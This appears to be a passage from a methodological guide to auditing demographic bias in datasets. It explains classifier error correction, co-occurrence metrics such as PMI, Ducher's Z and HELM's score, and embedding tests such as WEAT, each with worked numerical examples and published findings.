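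κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa statistic (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For race/ethnicity, κ averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the annotators and was 0.654 between the two annotators. If everyone used the eight labels (seven categories and "unclear") equally often, chance agreement would be 12.5%, and these kappas would mean agreement on about 68% and 70% of the images.

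So the classifier predicts one person's answer about as well as another person does. A more powerful model could not do much better, because perceived race depends on the observer, and these observers disagreed on about three images in ten. Some improvement is possible, since a classifier could match the average of many observers more closely than any two of them match each other. The limit on accuracy may also be lower for typical images. Girrbach and colleagues note that their annotators agreed more than those in other studies because the images had been sampled using the classifier's own labels.

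Agreement this low makes the label for any one person unreliable. The mistakes also cluster, so they don't cancel out in the totals. The annotators often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern. They also disagreed about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian, so a combined figure for those two groups is more trustworthy than separate ones. The classifier labelled White people "unclear" more often than others, so it probably undercounts them.

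### Correcting for classifier error

If an auditor knows how often a classifier is wrong, simple algebra can correct its totals. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of the group's members that the classifier labels as members. Specificity, Sp, is the share of everyone else that it labels as non-members. If the group's true share is p, the share that the classifier reports, q, is made up of correct labels and false alarms:

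q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If 2% of 100,000 faces belong to some group, a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% finds 1,600 of the 2,000 members. It also mislabels 3% of the other 98,000 people as members, which adds 2,940. It therefore reports 4,540 members, or 4.54%, and only 35% of those labels are correct. The formula recovers the true share: (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0154 ÷ 0.77 = 0.02. The auditor still cannot use it to identify which 1,600 labels are correct.

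When a group is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct labels, but this problem usually doesn't show up in test sets. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier was correct for 92% of the people it labelled Latino, but each of the eight labels made up an equal share of the test set. If the group made up 2% of the data and the error rates stayed the same, that figure would fall to about 62%. The effect is stronger for the fine-tuned DeBERTa model that Majumdar and colleagues tested, because about 70% of the texts in their benchmark were biased. With the same error rates, if only 1% of a web corpus were biased, about 4% of the texts the model flagged would be biased.

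When the group is small, a small error in the assumed specificity can also change the corrected estimate a lot. If the auditor assumes a specificity of 97% but the true figure is 96%, the estimate in the example rises from 2% to 3.3%. If the true figure is 98%, it falls to 0.7%. Hand-labelling a random sample gives a good estimate of specificity, but 1,000 faces will include only about 20 members of the group, too few to measure sensitivity well. For perceived race, the hand labels are opinions, so the corrected figure estimates what those annotators would have answered if they had labelled everything.

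A more serious problem occurs when error rates differ between contexts. Suppose half of a dataset is studio portraits and half is street scenes, and the group makes up 2% of each. Sensitivity is 80% in both, but specificity is 99% for portraits and 95% for street scenes. The average specificity is 97%, so the formula gives the right answer for the whole dataset. If the auditor applies 97% to each half, however, the formula gives an impossible −0.5% for portraits and 4.5% for street scenes. The auditor would conclude that the group appears mostly in street scenes, although it is equally common in both.

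Most audits compare contexts, for example by measuring who appears beside words about crime. A classifier that uses clothing or background to infer identity will overcount a group in the settings where people expect to see it, and this error will look like a stereotype in the data. The remedy is to measure the classifier's error rates separately in each context, which requires a new hand-labelled sample for each one.

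### Objections to inferring identity

Some critics object to these classifiers even when they are accurate. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined 58 papers on recognising gender from images, nearly all of them about faces. Almost 95% treated gender as binary, 72% treated it as unchangeable, and 60% treated it as a matter of physical features. In one paper, the researchers wrote of a picture tagged as female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!", and did not consider that the person might be transgender.

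Keyes describes two harms of software that infers gender. The first is misgendering, as when a billboard shows dresses to a trans man, or a bathroom door alerts security to a trans woman. Keyes argues that errors which fall mostly on one group amount to discrimination, even if the overall error rate is low. The second harm is erasure, because a study that relies on such software leaves out nonbinary people.

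Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that racial categories are products of history and politics, and that researchers who treat them as fixed traits make them seem natural. Race also has several dimensions, which can conflict. A man may tick "Latino" on a census form while strangers see him as white. His census answer suits research on population change, while strangers' perceptions suit research on racial profiling. Hanna and colleagues think researchers can still measure race, but should choose the dimension that fits their question, explain the choice, and not equate race with physical appearance.

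Perceived attributes suit some questions about training data. An image model learns from pixels and captions and has no access to how people identify, so a study of what it could have learned needs to measure how people look. But it should report that "3% of the people appear Latino", not that "3% are Latino".

Girrbach and colleagues accept much of the criticism and offer two safeguards. First, they use the labels only for statistics about whole groups, so no one in the photographs is subject to a decision based on a guessed label. This prevents most of the harm from misgendering but not erasure, and they acknowledge that using only two gender categories contributes to erasure. Second, they release the gender and race/ethnicity labels only on request, to researchers who accept terms that rule out surveillance and profiling. This offers limited protection because the machine-written captions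 for each person are public, and many describe "a woman" or "a man", so anyone could reconstruct much of the gender labelling.

Another response is to ask the people pictured to describe themselves. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, which Sony AI built from 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants consented, were paid, and reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age. They can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the money.

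Auditors can use FHIBE to test their tools, for example by counting how often a gender classifier contradicts a person's own pronouns. Its terms forbid using it to train models, except for methods of detecting or reducing bias. FHIBE is far too small to show who is on the web, and it isn't a random sample of humanity. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that participants had to pass an English test, that residents of mainland China and four American states could not take part, and that older people are underrepresented. People also sent in these photographs knowing what they were for, and a classifier may make different mistakes on a news picture or an advertisement, so an auditor cannot simply put FHIBE's error rates into the correction formula for a web dataset.

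## Measuring association by counting co-occurrences

An auditor who can find a group in a corpus, even roughly, can examine what it appears beside. The simplest method is to count co-occurrences, which are cases where two things appear in the same unit of data, such as a sentence or a captioned image. A bare count means little, because a common word co-occurs with almost everything. Researchers therefore measure association as how far the count departs from a stated baseline, but they use different baselines and express the departure in different ways. The same text can look balanced by one measure and show a strong association between a word and women by another.

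Suppose an auditor splits a corpus into short stretches of text, called windows, and keeps the five million that contain a female term such as "she" or a male term such as "he". Suppose also that no window contains both, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | With "nurse" | Without "nurse" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female terms | 3,000 | 997,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Male terms | 3,200 | 3,996,800 | 4,000,000 |
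| All windows | 6,200 | 4,993,800 | 5,000,000 |

### From a raw share to pointwise mutual information

Female terms appear in 3,000 of the 6,200 windows that contain "nurse", or 48%, but in only 20% of all windows. They are therefore about 2.4 times as common in "nurse" windows as in windows overall, even though a 48% share looks balanced on its own.

The relative change from baseline divides a group's share of the cases with a word by its share of all cases, then subtracts 1. Women make up 20% of all cases but 48.4% of those with "nurse", so their relative change is 0.484 ÷ 0.2 − 1, or +142%. For men it is −35%. A value of +100% means that the group's share has doubled, and −50% means that it has halved. Small groups can reach large percentages more easily because the maximum depends on the baseline. A group with 80% of all cases can gain at most 25%, while a group with 1% could gain 9,900%.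 Girrbach and colleagues used this measure to study which groups appear in LAION-400M images whose captions contain crime words.

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of how much more often two things co-occur than they would if they were independent:

PMI(female, nurse) = ln [ p(female, nurse) ÷ (p(female) × p(nurse)) ]

Here p(female, nurse) is the proportion of windows containing both, which is 0.0006. If the two were independent, it would be 0.2 × 0.00124, or 0.000248. The ratio is 2.42, the same as in the relative change, and its logarithm, the PMI, is 0.88. For men the PMI is −0.44. A doubling and a halving are both 0.69 from zero on this scale. PMI is older than research on bias. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Church and Hanks applied it to word pairs in 1990, drawing on psychological findings,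 such as that people respond faster to "nurse" just after seeing "doctor".

A single PMI value depends on which windows the auditor includes in the total. If the auditor adds five million windows that contain neither gendered terms nor "nurse", the PMI for women rises to 1.58 and the PMI for men rises from −0.44 to +0.25. Men now seem positively associated with nursing, although the text that mentions them has not changed.

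Subtracting one PMI from the other removes this problem. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) show why in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*. PMI can also be written as ln [ p(nurse | female) ÷ p(nurse) ], where p(nurse | female) is the proportion of windows with female terms that contain "nurse". The term p(nurse) is the same for both groups, so it cancels:

PMI(female, nurse) − PMI(male, nurse) = ln [ p(nurse | female) ÷ p(nurse | male) ]

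In the example this is ln(0.003 ÷ 0.0008), or 1.32. The exponential of 1.32 is 3.75, so "nurse" is 3.75 times as likely in a window with female terms as in one with male terms. Valentini and colleagues obtained a similar value for "nurse" in the English Wikipedia, 1.3159, which is a ratio of 3.73.

### Ducher's Z and the stereotypical-association score

*Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) recommends Ducher's Z, a measure from biology that runs from −1 to 1. Z is the difference between a count and the number expected by chance, divided by the largest difference possible in that direction. If "nurse" were independent of gender, 20% of its 6,200 windows, or 1,240, would have female terms. The actual number is 3,000 and the maximum is 6,200, so Z is (3,000 − 1,240) ÷ (6,200 − 1,240), or 0.35. For men, the count is below the expected number and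 the minimum is zero, so Z is −0.35.

Z has a fixed range, but increases for small groups look tiny on it. If a group's share is 1% in the whole corpus and 2% beside a particular word, the relative change is +100%, but Z is only 0.01. An auditor looking for stereotypes of a minority could easily miss this doubling if they reported only Z.

The last measure compares the groups' shares beside "nurse" with an equal split rather than with their shares in the rest of the corpus. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a benchmark for language models that includes a stereotypical-association score, calculated as follows.

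1. Take every text that contains a chosen term, such as "mathematician", and count the words in it that signal each group.
2. Turn the counts into shares.
3. Find the total variation distance between these shares and equal shares, which for two groups is the gap between either share and 50%.
4. Repeat for every term on a list and average the results.

If "mathematician" appears with three male words and one female word, the shares are 75% male and 25% female, and the score is 0.25. The maximum score with two groups is 0.5. Counting one gendered word per window gives "nurse" in the example a score of 0.016, which is close to zero.

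That result seems inconsistent with a ratio of 3.75. In effect, women's low presence in the corpus and their strong association with nursing have cancelled out in the score. "Tuesday" presumably has no association with gender, so about 20% of its windows would have female terms. Its score would then be 0.3, and it would be ranked as far more stereotyped than "nurse".

The same thing happens in real data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) applied the score to 220 occupations in a sample of Dolma, and only 28 appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. Construction jobs scored 0.37, while healthcare support scored 0.01 and cleaning 0.02. Thaler and colleagues attribute the low scores of typically female sectors to women's low presence overall. The score also has no sign, so "homemaker", at 84.8% female, would score 0.35, close to the figure for construction.

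HELM allows for other reference distributions, and *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package that implements the score, also treats the reference as separate from the count. If the reference were the corpus's own 20% and 80%, "nurse" would score 0.28 and "Tuesday" would score zero. Equal shares make more sense for judging text that a model writes, which is HELM's intended use. A reader of that text sees how often nurses are women and has no reason to adjust for how rarely women appear elsewhere.

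### Why the numbers disagree

| Measure | Value for "nurse" | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw female share | 48% | How often the gendered windows with "nurse" have female terms |
| Relative change from baseline | +142% | How much larger that share is than women's share of all windows |
| PMI difference | 1.32 (a ratio of 3.75) | How much more likely "nurse" is near female terms than near male ones |
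| Ducher's Z | 0.35 | How far the count has moved from chance towards its maximum |
| Distance from equal shares | 0.016 | How far the windows with "nurse" are from an even split |

The measures disagree mostly about which female-to-male ratio counts as zero. Among the windows with "nurse", the ratio of female to male is 3,000 to 3,200, or 0.94. This equals the 3.75 from the PMI difference multiplied by the ratio in the whole corpus, which is 0.25. Within one corpus, the corpus ratio is the same for every word, so ranking words by female share gives the same order as ranking them by PMI difference. Relative change also gives this order, as does Z for words rarer than either group. Only the distance from equal shares gives a different order, because it ignores which group has the larger share.

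The choice matters more when an auditor compares corpora. In a second corpus with as many female windows as male ones, "nurse" could again have a female share of 48%, but the PMI difference would be −0.06, a very slight lean towards men. An auditor comparing only raw shares would report no difference between the two corpora for "nurse". To separate a word's association with a group from how often that group appears, auditors should therefore use the PMI difference and report each group's overall share beside it.

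### Odds ratio and confidence interval

A ratio of 3.75 could be a fluke if it comes from a handful of windows. Valentini and colleagues' method for judging this relies on the odds ratio, a standard statistic for tables with two rows and two columns. It replaces the proportion of female windows that contain "nurse" with the odds, meaning windows with the word divided by windows without it:

odds ratio = (3,000 ÷ 997,000) ÷ (3,200 ÷ 3,996,800) = 3.76

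This is almost the same as 3.75 because "nurse" is rare, so leaving its own windows out of the denominators hardly changes them. The approximation would fail for a word that appears in a large part of the windows. Statisticians already have a formula for the standard error of a log odds ratio, and for a rare word it reduces to the two small counts:

standard error ≈ √(1 ÷ 3,000 + 1 ÷ 3,200) = 0.025

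The 95% confidence interval is the PMI difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from 1.27 to 1.37, or from 3.57 to 3.94 as a ratio. If the corpus were a hundredth of the size, with 30 and 32 windows, the estimate would stay the same but the interval for the ratio would run from 2.3 to 6.2.

The formula assumes that each window is independent evidence, but duplicated text is common in these web corpora. If every sentence about nurses appeared four times, the count would be four times too large and the true interval would be twice as wide as the calculated one. An auditor should therefore remove duplicates first or treat the calculated width as a minimum.

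Counting a whole corpus leaves no sampling error for an interval to describe. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues leave out sampling corrections for this reason, since a model trains on one particular dataset whatever the wider population looks like. An interval is useful for a claim about web text in general, or when the auditor has only looked at a sample. In their later *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), the same three researchers used a sample of faces and bootstrapped intervals for Z by drawing 1,000 random resamples from their data, recalculating Z for each, and looking at how much it varied.

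### A test against employment figures

To validate the PMI difference, Valentini and colleagues calculated it for occupations in a 2014 copy of the English Wikipedia and compared the results with women's share of each occupation in the United States. The correlation was 0.69. Two embedding-based measures, which also capture associations between words that never appear together, each reached 0.71. The researchers repeated the test with names that both women and men use, and the correlation was 0.78 for PMI and 0.75 for the embeddings.

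Each PMI difference also comes with a standard error, so Valentini and colleagues could give less weight to occupations with few co-occurrences, which raised the correlation to 0.79. For names, the same weighting lowered it slightly, to 0.75. They stress that they wanted to show that the methods perform comparably, not to determine which is best.

A high correlation here means that the measure detects gender in text, but not necessarily stereotypes, because an encyclopedia that reported the workforce accurately and without prejudice would produce the same pattern. To find out whether Wikipedia exaggerates gender differences between occupations, an auditor would have to check how far each occupation's score is from the value that employment figures predict.

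### Rare words and normalised PMI

Auditors often want a list of the words most skewed towards a group, and the results depend heavily on the choice of measure. Aka and colleagues showed this using Open Images, a dataset with nearly 20,000 different labels such as "car" and "smiling". They took the labels that a classifier had predicted for each image, ranked them by how much more strongly they were associated with "woman" than with "man", and compared the top 100 under several measures.

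The PMI difference ranked rare labels highest, with "Treggings" and "Boho-chic" near the top. Labels in its top 100 appeared on between 15 and 10,551 images each. The team also tried demographic parity, which subtracts one conditional probability from the other instead of dividing one by the other. This gave high ranks to common labels such as "Happiness" and "Fashion", and every label in its top 100 appeared on at least 6,104 images. For "nurse" in the example, the parity gap is 0.003 − 0.0008, or 0.22 percentage points, and no word as rare as "nurse" could have a gap of more than 0.62 points.

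In theory the PMI difference doesn't depend on how common a word is. The trouble is noise. A rare label can reach an enormous ratio when only one image pairs it with men, and a ranking of thousands of labels brings such accidents to the top. Aka and colleagues recommend normalised PMI, which divides PMI by a quantity that grows as the pair gets rarer:

normalised PMI = PMI(female, nurse) ÷ −ln p(female, nurse)

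The result is 1 if two things always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. For "nurse" it is 0.12 for women and −0.06 for men, a gap of 0.18. A word with the same ratio of 3.75 but a tenth of the windows would have a gap of 0.14, so rarity reduces the gap slightly. The top 100 labels by this measure included both rare and common ones. "Long Hair", which was on 56,832 images, was close to "Dido Flip", a hairstyle label on 140.

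Normalised PMI exaggerates the difference between a combination that never occurs and one that is very rare. In one dataset of facial expressions that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues examined, no picture labelled "disgust" showed anyone over 70, and very few labelled "fear" did. Normalised PMI was −1 for disgust but only −0.22 for fear, while Z was −1 and −0.9. This happens because normalised PMI stays close to zero for a rare pair until the count reaches exactly zero. If chance predicts 100 pictures out of 100,000 and there are only 10, normalised PMI is −0.25 and Z is −0.9. Across 20 such datasets the two measures ranked combinations almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, so Dominguez-Catena and colleagues preferred Z because its values are easier to interpret. Z scores are also unreliable for rare groups, so they left out any group below 1% of the data in their LAION-5B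 study.

Confidence intervals address the noise more directly than either measure. Suppose a word appears in four windows with female terms and one with male terms in the example corpus. Its ratio is 16, well above that of "nurse", but its interval runs from 1.8 to over 140. Ranking words by the lower end of the interval would put "nurse" first, at 3.57, and each score could still be read as "at least this many times as likely".

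### Smoothing and cut-offs

If a word never appears near female terms, calculating its PMI difference requires the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The usual remedy, smoothing, adds a small constant to the counts, but the result can depend heavily on the constant. For a word that appears in ten windows of the example corpus, all with male terms, adding 0.01 to each count gives a PMI difference of −5.5, while adding 1 gives −1.0. Even if the word had nothing to do with gender, all ten windows would have male terms about 11% of the time by chance.

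When a corpus mentions men more often than women, chance errors of this kind also tend to make rare neutral words look male. A neutral word with ten windows has about one chance in ten million of having no male terms in any of them.

Most studies therefore ignore rare words. Girrbach and colleagues required a category to appear at least 100 times in LAION-400M's captions, and Valentini and colleagues used the same minimum for Wikipedia. This minimum removes the worst cases but not all of the noise. If a neutral word had 100 windows in the example corpus, about 20 of them would contain female terms, and the word's ratio could easily fall between 0.6 and 1.6.

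Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested whether word frequency distorts the measure by randomly shuffling a 2021 copy of the English Wikipedia. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its context, so any remaining association must come from the method. They averaged the results of five shuffles. The PMI difference showed no clear trend with frequency, though it was slightly skewed towards men at all frequencies. The embedding measures they tested did show a trend. They suggest that the measures reflect the difference in frequency between the gendered words, as "he" appears 11.8 million times in that copy and "she" 3.5 million.

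### Windows, sentences and documents

Measures differ in how close two words must be to count as co-occurring. Valentini and colleagues used a window of ten words. Thaler and colleagues retrieved documents that mention an occupation but counted gendered terms only in the same sentence as the occupation. HELM's score uses the whole of each generated text.

Words that co-occur in a narrow unit, such as a sentence, are more likely to be related, but counting by sentence misses pairs like "nurse" and "she" in "The nurse came in. She looked tired." Counting by document catches these pairs but also adds many unrelated ones. A long news article will probably contain both "he" and "she", whatever it says about nurses, which pulls the ratio of the two counts towards 1. Two audits of the same corpus can therefore report different strengths of association only because one counted within sentences and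 the other within documents.

Real data also breaks the assumption that no window contains terms for both groups. An auditor can count such a window for both groups, drop it, or assign it to the group whose term is closer to the word being measured. Images raise a similar problem because a caption describes the whole picture. If a picture shows a woman and a man, the caption "doctor and nurse" doesn't identify which of them is the doctor. Girrbach and colleagues found that 17% of the LAION-400M images with people show both women and men. When measuring how gender is associated with occupations and other social categories, they kept only images that show only women or only men. This avoids the ambiguity but excludes every picture of women and men working together.

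The text must also be written spontaneously. The 2025 survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* rules out PMI for HolisticBias, a collection of test sentences built around group terms. Any association in those sentences reflects how the designers combined the words.

### Word lists

To measure gender associations, Valentini and colleagues used eight female terms, including "she", "her", "woman" and "daughter", and eight male terms. In the 2021 Wikipedia, "she" and "her" make up 86% of the occurrences of the female terms, so the measure is mostly a pronoun count. Adding "mother" would change the results little for most words, but could change them a lot for "homemaker" or "pregnancy".

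Word lists can easily contain oddities, as HELM's do. Its female list includes "femen" in the place where the male list has "males", so it apparently misses the word "females". Its list of professions includes "businesswoman", "policeman" and "housewife", which already specify a gender. For race, the benchmark uses lists of White, Hispanic and Asian surnames. It has no list for Black people, and its White list contains "Jackson" and "Williams", which are also common among Black Americans. A low racial association score is therefore not evidence of how a text treats Black people, and the measure will count some Black people's names as White.

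Publishing the lists, as HELM did, at least lets others find such problems. An auditor can also recalculate the results with one term removed at a time to see whether a finding depends on a single word.

### Testing thousands of words at once

At the usual 5% threshold, a test wrongly flags one neutral word in twenty, so an auditor who tests 10,000 neutral words will find about 500 "significant" associations. To address this, Valentini and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged words. The auditor sorts the words from lowest to highest p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the word were neutral. With 10,000 words and a limit of 5%, the threshold is 0.000005 for the first word, 0.00001 for the second, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The auditor then finds the last word whose p-value is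 below its threshold and flags that word and all those before it.

After this correction, the associations for most of the occupations in their Wikipedia test were still significant, and the exceptions had values close to zero. In web-scale corpora, even small differences can be significant. With counts as large as those for "nurse", a ratio of only 1.06 would be significant, and few people would call a 6% difference a stereotype. The size of the ratio and the lower end of its interval are more informative than whether it differs significantly from 1.

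### What counts cannot see

All these measures treat text as a bag of words, meaning an unordered set without grammar. Each of the following adds one to a cell of the table:

- "She is not a nurse" counts as a link between women and nursing, although it denies one.
- A newspaper that quotes a politician saying women are born nurses, in order to criticise him, adds to the association it is attacking.
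- So does a campaigner who writes "Stop assuming that every nurse is a woman".
- "He thanked the nurse" links nursing with men, although the man is presumably a patient.

The confusion can be more serious with other words. "The Muslim shopkeeper chased off the attacker" pairs "Muslim" with "attacker" just as a sentence about a Muslim attacker would. Images have the same problem. As Aka and colleagues note, a flat list of labels doesn't show how the things in a picture are related, so "man" and "bike" could describe a cyclist or a pedestrian beside a parked bicycle.

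These errors distort the ratio when they affect one group more than the other. If a tenth of the windows counted for each group are negations, correcting for them lowers both proportions by a tenth and the ratio is still 3.75. But counter-speech is likely to affect groups unevenly, because people argue against a stereotype only where one exists.

An auditor can estimate the effect by reading a random sample of windows. Suppose the gendered word refers to the nurse in 80% of the female windows but only 40% of the male ones, where it usually refers to a patient or a doctor. That leaves 2,400 windows about female nurses and 1,280 about male ones, and the ratio doubles to 7.5. The raw count therefore understated the association by half. In another corpus it might overstate it, and an auditor can't tell which from the total alone. A language model could read many more windows, though its mistakes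 may also differ between groups.

HELM's designers also point to a problem caused by what linguists call marking. Writers tend to mention a person's group when they find it unexpected, so "a Black surgeon" is a likelier phrase than "a white surgeon", and "male nurse" is likelier than "female nurse". Each "male nurse" adds to the count for men, even though the writer chose the phrase because they think of nurses as women. A strong stereotype can therefore weaken the measured association. Word frequencies in the 2021 Wikipedia fit this pattern. "Female" appears 282,000 times and "male" only 181,000, even though "he" is more than three times as common as "she". Marking is probably not the only reason for this reversal, but it is hard to explain without it.

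Finally, a count for "nurse" leaves out "matron", "RN" and every other term for the same job. If "matron" appeared in another 300 windows with female terms and 20 with male terms, adding it would raise the ratio from 3.75 to 4.1. Valentini and colleagues advise adding synonyms and other forms of each word to the lists, but this only helps with terms the auditor can think of. Embeddings can capture some of the links between related terms without a list.

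## Measuring association with embeddings

A word embedding model turns a corpus into a table in which each word has a row of numbers, usually about 300. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar rows, so "matron" ends up close to "nurse" even if no auditor thinks to list it. The distances between rows summarise a corpus too large to read.

### Learning a word from its neighbours

The model learns by predicting missing words. *Speciesism in everyday language*, a study of how people write about animals, gives the example "please put the knife on the table". The program removes "knife", tries to predict it from the surrounding words, and adjusts its numbers to make the right answer more probable. "Fork" and "plate" fit the same gap, so over many sentences their numbers come to resemble those of "knife". Research on bias mostly uses two methods, skip-gram and GloVe. Skip-gram, part of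 the word2vec family that appeared in 2013, predicts the surrounding words from the word instead. GloVe works from a table of how often words occur together.

Both methods are closely related to the counting measures. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, cite a proof that the usual form of skip-gram in effect compresses a table of every word pair's PMI, shifted by a constant. One widely used GloVe embedding covers 2.2 million words. A full table of pairs would have nearly 5 trillion cells, most of them empty, while the embedding has 660 million numbers. It can't reproduce every cell exactly, so it estimates missing values from words that appear in similar contexts.

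### WEAT step by step

The best-known way to measure bias in an embedding is adapted from a psychology test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words with two keys as fast as they can. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, which psychologists take as a sign that they associate flowers with pleasantness. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) replaced reaction times with cosine similarity. The resulting Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

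The first step gives each target word w a score, which is positive if the word is closer to A than to B:

s(w) = average cosine similarity of w to the words in A − average cosine similarity of w to the words in B

The second step compares the two target sets:

effect size d = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s across all target words

In this small example with invented similarities, X contains three typically male jobs, Y contains three typically female jobs, A contains "he" and "man", and B contains "she" and "woman".

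| Target word | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| mechanic | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| carpenter | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.38 | −0.18 |
| librarian | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| hairdresser | 0.17 | 0.29 | −0.12 |

The averages are 0.12 and −0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.127, so d is 0.24 ÷ 0.127, or 1.89, out of a maximum of 2. If every similarity were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.89, because it measures the gap between the averages relative to the standard deviation.

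The third step is a permutation test. It splits the six target words equally between X and Y in every possible way and finds the share of arrangements that give a larger difference than the original. None of the 20 arrangements does, so the p-value is 0 by the published formula, or 1 in 20 if the original is counted too. Two sets of 25 words have about 126 trillion arrangements, so a program can only try a random sample.

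### What WEAT found

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the preprint of the WEAT paper, applies the test to a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl. Its word lists come from the psychologists' experiments.

| Association | d in people (IAT) | d in the embedding (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
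| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male terms with science, female terms with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

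The directions agree in every row, but the sizes are not comparable because the IAT's effect sizes describe variation among people and WEAT's describe variation among words. A WEAT d of 1.81 doesn't mean that web text has a stronger career stereotype than the 38,797 people who took that version of the IAT.

A variant of the test scores single words instead of sets. Across 50 occupations, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the share of workers in each occupation who were women. Across 50 first names used by both sexes, they correlated at 0.84 with the share of people with each name who were women. The method therefore measures a harmless preference for flowers, a racial prejudice and a correct fact about employment in the same way, so a reader can't distinguish them by the score alone.

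### A century of American English

Researchers can compare periods because the same procedure works on any corpus. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) used one embedding for each decade of the twentieth century, trained on books and a historical corpus, and a modern one trained on Google News. They averaged the vectors of each group's words and measured how much closer an occupation was to one average than to the other.

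In the Google News embedding, R-squared between these scores and the log odds that a worker in the occupation was a woman was 0.46. Occupations with roughly equal numbers of women and men scored near zero. The relationship was stable over time. In any decade from 1910 to 1990, a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% female.

To separate stereotypes from the actual gender makeup of the workforce, Garg and colleagues used crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding scores, and the employment figures accounted for 41%. When both were included in one regression, only the ratings remained significant. The two predictors overlap, and American crowd workers are not a representative sample of the public, but the result suggests that the embedding captures beliefs about jobs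 as well as the proportions of men and women who do them.

Associations with adjectives changed more. The adjectives associated with women changed sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for intelligence became more associated with women, while words for physical appearance showed no clear trend. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 and outside the top hundred by 1990, though Garg and colleagues warn that the rank of any one word is noisy. For Asian Americans, whom they identified by 20 mostly Chinese surnames, the top adjectives included "barbaric" and "cruel" in 1910 and "inhibited" and "passive" in 1990.

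The surname method has flaws that aren't visible in the scores. It produced almost identical surname lists for Black and White Americans, so the study leaves out Black Americans. The occupation most strongly associated with White Americans was "smith", which is also a common surname.

### Images and image-text models

Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted WEAT to pictures by replacing word vectors with image embeddings. They replicated eight human biases, including those about race and gender. The evidence base is small, as the catalogue *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists about 200 images, some from Google Image Search, for 15 tests.

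A network with random weights is a useful control because it has learned nothing from data. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) ran the image test on such a network and still got significant results in some categories. The paper concludes that the biases it had measured for combinations of race and gender were probably false positives.

CLIP places images and texts in one embedding space, so a test can measure how close photographs of people are to pleasant words. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 tests on 131 CLIP models. Of the 3,406 results, 79% were in the same direction as human bias. Tests involving flowers and musical instruments had average effect sizes above 1, while the results for social groups were weaker and varied more.

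Some associations also changed direction with the medium. In image-only tests, older people were closer to pleasant content, while in text-only tests, younger people were. Reporting a single "age bias" for CLIP would therefore be misleading. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the names used to represent older people are rare in text, so the models may represent them poorly. The choice of training dataset did predict a model's scores, but model architecture, model size and the amount of data had no significant effect. The scores reflect the data only indirectly, through the model trained on it.

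### First-order and second-order association

Two words have a first-order association if they appear together, and a second-order association if they appear in similar contexts, whether or not they ever appear together. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of "Toronto" and "Melbourne", which are close in an embedding because people write similar things about both cities. PMI measures only first-order association, and embeddings mix the two.

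Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much this mixing matters. They devised a score for skip-gram embeddings that would equal a scaled PMI difference if the compression lost no information, so they could compare each word's gender association in Wikipedia with that in the embedding. The association of "nurse" with women rose from 0.19 in the text to 1.05 in the embedding. The average strength of association for 68 stereotyped words, regardless of direction, rose from 0.25 to 0.45, while for 200 neutral words it stayed at about 0.12. "Architect" was associated slightly more with women in the text but more with men in the embedding.

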